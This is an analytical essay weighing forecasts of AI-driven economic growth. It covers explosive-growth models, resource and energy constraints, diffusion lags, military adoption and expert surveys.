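The weak-link and industrial models give largely the same result if machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulation, growth explodes once no task requires a person. Trammell and Korinek also conclude from their review of the economic theory that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research. Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. He is right, but nobody has shown that full automation will happen soon.

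Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, rewiring an old building and negotiating a delicate deal. Binder replies that industrial growth does not need most of these. A steelworks can expand even if AI can't look after children. Rewiring supports the weak-link argument better, since factories need electricians too, though a new factory is easier to wire than an old building.

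Binder also argues that output could grow a lot even if machines couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The weak point is the assumption that workers can switch tasks. If 5 out of 100 workers do the last task at the start, automation frees the other 95. If only a tenth of those 95 can learn the last task, 14.5 workers can do it instead of 100, and production can grow only 2.9-fold. A shortage of one rare skill could therefore limit growth much more than the number of tasks suggests.

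People might also find ways to avoid a scarce input. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* argues that this happened in the Industrial Revolution, when growth accelerated as economies came to depend less on land. Similarly, a builder might replace on-site wiring with wall panels machine-wired in a factory. The weak-link model allows new ways of doing each task but treats the list of tasks as fixed.

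The remaining disagreement is mostly about dates. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who found much of Jones's analysis sensible, expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation is slow because of the tasks that AI and robots can't do, so the simulation provides little evidence about an economy where they can do all human work, and better evidence about the years before that.

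### Physical output or GDP?

The forecasts differ partly because Binder counts physical output such as steel, electricity and machines, while Jones and Tonetti forecast income.

Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on personal care, and robots make ten times as many goods while care stays the same. Measured at the old prices, total output is 5.5 times as large. But if people value goods and care according to the two-task formula, they are only 1.82 times as well off, because they already have plenty of goods and would rather have more care. Care would also become very expensive compared with goods.

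Binder accepts that this would happen but says it would not stop factories from multiplying. He uses physical output partly because the prices behind GDP would change so much, and partly because military power depends on how much a country can build. A tenfold rise in steel and electricity output could therefore change the balance of power between countries without making people ten times as well off. The history of computing is a reason not to equate the two, but computing power is one product, and Binder's forecast covers nearly everything that factories make.

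### Would resources and energy run out?

Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on growth. Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful, but copper is a bigger problem. In an economy ten times as large as today's, miners would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper, because they would have used up the richer ores. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

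Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that there is enough oil to build one more economy of today's size, but not four more with current methods. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would do enormous damage to the climate.

He therefore also modelled an economy that runs entirely on clean electricity, using projected costs for 2030. If plants run around the clock and construction delays are ignored, the economy doubles in about 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 years on solar power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so growth on solar power would be slower than he estimated.

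A solar panel also takes time to produce as much energy as it took to make. In an online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter argued that this limits how fast robots could multiply. Another replied that current panels take about a year but that physics allows a shorter time, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two. The delay is therefore compatible with a doubling time of a year or two, but it is a problem for the faster stages that Davidson and Hadshar describe unless solar technology improves greatly.

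Computer chips may limit growth more than minerals do. Another reader asked whether manufacturers could double their output of advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back growth for long, and that extra investment can make up for long construction times. But the input-output tables do not separate the most advanced chips from others, and a single missing machine can stop a chip factory, however little it costs relative to the whole economy. Binder said he had not studied this in detail.

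### Who would reinvest, and who would buy?

Binder's fastest growth requires investing nearly all output in more factories. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment stays at 20% of GDP, about the current American rate. China has invested around 40% for most of the past two decades, but no large economy has come close to 100%.

Binder thinks competition would push investment up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can grow by up to 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Few governments would want to let a rival get that far ahead. Owners of robot factories would have a similar reason to keep investing, since those who spent their profits would soon be much smaller than those who reinvested them.

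The argument is stronger for rivals who fear each other than for a country that feels safe. But growth could still be fast with less investment. In Binder's transition model, an economy that invests only 20% of GDP doubles its utilities in under six years, or grows them by more than 12% a year, if plants run around the clock and construction delays are ignored. Differences in saving therefore cannot explain most of the gap between his results and the slower weak-link simulation.

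Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the output. The reader argued that if everything is ultimately made for people, the economy can't grow faster than people's demand for things, and nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder answered that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before a lack of demand limited growth.

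But wanting something creates a market only if people can pay for it. If robots took most jobs, many people would need income from shares, taxes on the robots' owners or some other source. Without it, output might go to fewer people, or to uses that need no consumers. Others in the discussion pointed out that an arms race could absorb any amount of production. Demand is therefore unlikely to limit the first few doublings of output, but it could greatly affect what the factories make.

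### Possible or likely?

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. A commenter who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description of the calculation, because input-output tables can show that there is enough steel and machinery for output to double every year or two, but not that anyone will build capable robots or that governments will let companies use them on that scale.

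Binder separately argues that an automated economy is likely because it would be so profitable, and so useful in war, that some country would allow it even if others refused. This makes a permanent worldwide refusal hard to imagine, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because every government might hesitate for years while watching the others.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to prevent it. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, mainly because regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation are uncertain. One of the objections they found more compelling was that machines might take over tasks so gradually that the gains would be spread over many decades. Even then, if full automation did eventually come, most of the growth could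 arrive in the final few years.

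## Could advanced AI shorten the lags themselves?

Unlike the electric motor, advanced AI could redesign factories to suit its own use. It could also write permit applications, train workers and plan construction, so the lags of earlier technologies may overstate the ones it will face. How much time it could save depends on how much of each delay is work that people do and how much is waiting, such as for fractures to occur in a drug trial or for neighbours to agree to construction.

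### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Researchers invent language models, companies build them into code editors, and people use those editors to make simple apps. Eventually, software tailored to each user becomes normal.

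Invention is slow where knowledge has to come from experiments on people, as with medicines or economic policy, because societies limit how many such experiments they accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more AI research means proportionally more progress. They point to an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

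Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious damage. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced more data that was used to improve the driving further. But this took over two decades, because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as was safe.

Early adopters then have to learn what a product is good for. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which spend longer on hard questions. Almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, but use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. A supplier can therefore sometimes remove this kind of delay by changing the product.

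Adaptation often requires many people to change at once. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Safety concerns slow adaptation further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex methods are harder to check. A tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

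The 2025 guide restates the argument more simply. AI helps or harms people when it is deployed, not when it is developed, and many of the limits on deployment lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, without relieving the real bottleneck.

Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these limits should stay in place, so their argument is partly a recommendation. They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop better ones. This looks closer than it did in 2025. By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But faster self-improvement would directly shorten only the invention stage.

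Some of the delays they blame on safety were technical, which weakens their historical evidence. Hospitals had good reason to distrust a sepsis tool that missed most cases, and a tool that found nearly all of them might have spread much faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, makes a similar point about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because AI has learned inefficiently from data.

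Faster learning would not remove the need to prove safety, though. The 3/n rule used for rare side effects implies that a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is below 1 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take a year and a half to cover that distance.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology did.

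### AI as a worker

Binder expects advanced AI to spread more like skilled workers entering an economy than like cars or trains, because AI could learn how a firm works, as a new employee does, instead of the firm having to learn how to use it. AI Futures Project likewise argues that people can fit AI into their work as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often without waiting for their employer's approval.

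AI adoption is hard to measure, as estimates from medicine show. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. With a gap this large, the researchers probably asked different groups of doctors and counted different things as use.

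The comparison with workers is strongest for jobs that people already do at a computer. Even there, an employer hiring an engineer can rely on a degree, references and settled law about who is liable for mistakes. AI has little of this so far. But a regulator or insurer could check one model and apply the result to millions of copies, whereas every human engineer has to qualify separately.

Putting AI workers into existing jobs might also bring only a small part of the gain, just as electric motors did little for factories until engineers rearranged the whole plant. AI could plan such a reorganisation, but managers would still have to agree to it, including some whose own jobs it would abolish.

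Binder also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable if the delay is a few years, but a 30-year delay, which the history of electricity would allow, is longer than the 20-year range of arrival dates. The argument therefore can't settle the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the delay will be short.

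AI Futures Project adds that the most aggressive adopters, not cautious hospitals, will determine how fast AI spreads. This is convincing in industries where a fast firm can take customers from a slow one. It is less convincing where every firm needs the same permit or power line, because aggressive adopters then have to wait as long as everyone else.

### A century of science in ten years

Dario Amodei's forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* falls between these positions. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

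Amodei rejected the idea that advanced AI would transform the world within days. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and public fears also hold back technologies that work. He expected these limits to restrict AI heavily at first, and less as it found ways around them, such as laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. He was less confident that the benefits would reach poor countries quickly, because that depends more on institutions than on inventions.

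A tenfold speed-up in discovery is compatible with slow trials as long as the discoveries don't depend on one another. Suppose scientists make a century's worth of medical discoveries in ten years, and each needs another eight years of trials and review. Patients would have all the resulting treatments after 18 years instead of 108. But if ten advances each had to build on the trial results of the one before, trials and review would take 80 years, however fast the laboratories were. Medicine lies between these extremes, so Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how often scientists would have to wait for trial results before taking the next step.

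### Which delays could AI shorten?

The table rates the main sources of delay. The ratings are rough judgements, because hardly anyone has measured how much time AI saves on each.

| Source of delay | How much AI could shorten it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and design | Much | People spend most of this time writing, checking and calculating, and many copies of an AI can do that at once |
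| Coordination and scarce skills | Some | AI can plan schedules and guide inexperienced workers, but landowners and rival firms still have to agree |
| Construction and parts supply | Some, after a delay | Better planning helps immediately, but robots and new parts factories help only once someone has built them |
| Disease progression and long-term safety | Little directly | Fractures and late side effects take time to appear, though better drugs need fewer patients and fewer attempts |
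| Political consent | Unclear, perhaps negative | AI can help officials answer objections, but rapid change may create more opponents |

Even for paperwork, AI could save less time than it appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in law and science, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo each other. If a developer can use AI to draft a 3,600-page environmental statement in a day, an opponent can use it to find a hundred possible errors by the next morning. The agency then has more objections to answer, and a judge still has to hear the case.

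Coordination is hard to speed up when one refusal can block a project. If AI negotiators cut the risk of a dispute with each of 500 landowners along a power line from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that all of them would agree would still be only about 8%. AI might help more by finding a route that crosses fewer properties.

If AI sped up applications, the queue for grid connections could grow longer unless AI also helped the grid operator connect plants faster. Connecting plants requires transformers and crews as well as studies.

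AI can search health records for long-term harms from drugs that people have taken for years, but no such records exist for a new drug. Better models of the body could eventually replace some of the missing evidence. However, regulators would first want to see the models' predictions come true, and they would have to wait ten years to check predictions of ten-year effects.

Politics is the hardest to predict. AI Futures Project suggests that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The same ability would give the public a reason to distrust the companies and demand stricter rules. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat advanced AI as something that dissolves human institutions. Their objection is strongest where people disagree about what they want, because a cleverer plan for a reactor doesn't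 settle whether a town should accept it.

### Emergencies, rivals and opponents

Institutions sometimes move much faster without AI. The pandemic shortened vaccine trials, and the loss of Russian gas sped up German permitting. In both cases most people could see the danger and agreed on the remedy. An AI boom might not produce such agreement, because people would disagree about whether the emergency was slow adoption or the AI itself.

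Rivalry can have a similar effect, because a government that fears falling behind may relax its rules even if most voters would rather keep them. But public resistance can also slow adoption. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The protest changed Google's policy for seven years, until the company lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025, but the programme continued with other companies.

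### The US military as a test

If strong motives were enough to overcome the barriers, the American military should adopt AI quickly. It has a budget of about $1 trillion a year, a powerful rival in China and orders from its leaders to become "AI-first". AI Futures Project also expects the military to be one of the three most important early adopters, along with AI companies and government officials.

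*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers and judges which would fall in a total war with an equal opponent.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software for recognising objects works about 30% worse on devices small enough for drones | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
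| Culture | For about a decade, the Army paired attack helicopters with an unsuitable drone | Gives way after early resistance |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of a single type of drone | Shrinks quickly |
| Politics | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | Many drone parts come from China | Remains for parts the country can't make |
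| Testing | An unmanned helicopter flew in 2013, but the Navy cleared it for use only in 2019 | Speeds up, down to a minimum level of safety |
| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Remains, because units need training and new tactics |
| Human oversight | Commanders have to approve the use of force | Speeds up but remains |

The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows the limits of peacetime motives. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds, mostly of a model that costs about $100,000, while many drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. To avoid new bureaucracy, the Pentagon funded the programme with money from the armed services instead of giving it its own budget, but the services then made it follow their existing purchasing procedures.

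Software spread much faster. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets that analysts could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. This changed the work of a central command that already had the data and the staff, and did not require thousands of units to change how they fight. Steckler notes that faster targeting in the war with Iran did not bring strategic success.

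The military also fielded a cheap attack drone quickly, using it in combat less than a year after SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025. The drone was copied from a proven Iranian design, which saved much of the usual development time.

Ukraine better shows what a country does when its survival is at stake. It cut testing and approval for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. This was possible partly because the drones were cheap, so soldiers could stop using one that failed. But urgency did not make fully autonomous drones reliable, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 human pilots in 2025. It still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them.

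The Pentagon has since relaxed its own rules. War on the Rocks reports that over 18 months the department removed many barriers to AI that Congress had not written into law. The article calls this necessary but insufficient, because broad adoption also needs trained people and infrastructure.

Strong motives therefore seem to speed up procedures far more than they speed up training or the supply of parts. The evidence is limited, however, because the AI in these cases was not advanced. A system that could fly as well as the best pilots would remove some of the technical problems and much of the training. The military also differs from private industry, where a firm that adopts new technology too slowly can go bankrupt.

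### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to have noticeable but moderate effects. A survey from October 2025 to February 2026 covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave a 47% chance of moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14% chance of rapid progress. Moderate progress includes AI that can run partly autonomous laboratories.

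The full working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI progress were rapid, with systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% in that case, and AI to cause about half of that fall.

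At 4% a year the economy doubles in about 18 years, compared with Binder's one or two years for physical output. Part of the gap is because the rapid scenario does not assume that machines can do everything. AI also advanced in the months after the survey closed, so some respondents may now expect faster progress. But they disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive, and better AI models don't directly settle that disagreement.

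Answers also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is better evidence of how unreliable such dates are than of how long diffusion takes.

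Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that no model with validated parameters links AI's technical abilities to economy-wide change. They recommend building models that include regulation, organisations and infrastructure, and tracking how often firms use AI and for which tasks. They also warn that data on current AI may not resolve the disagreement, because a much more capable system might overcome barriers that today's systems cannot.
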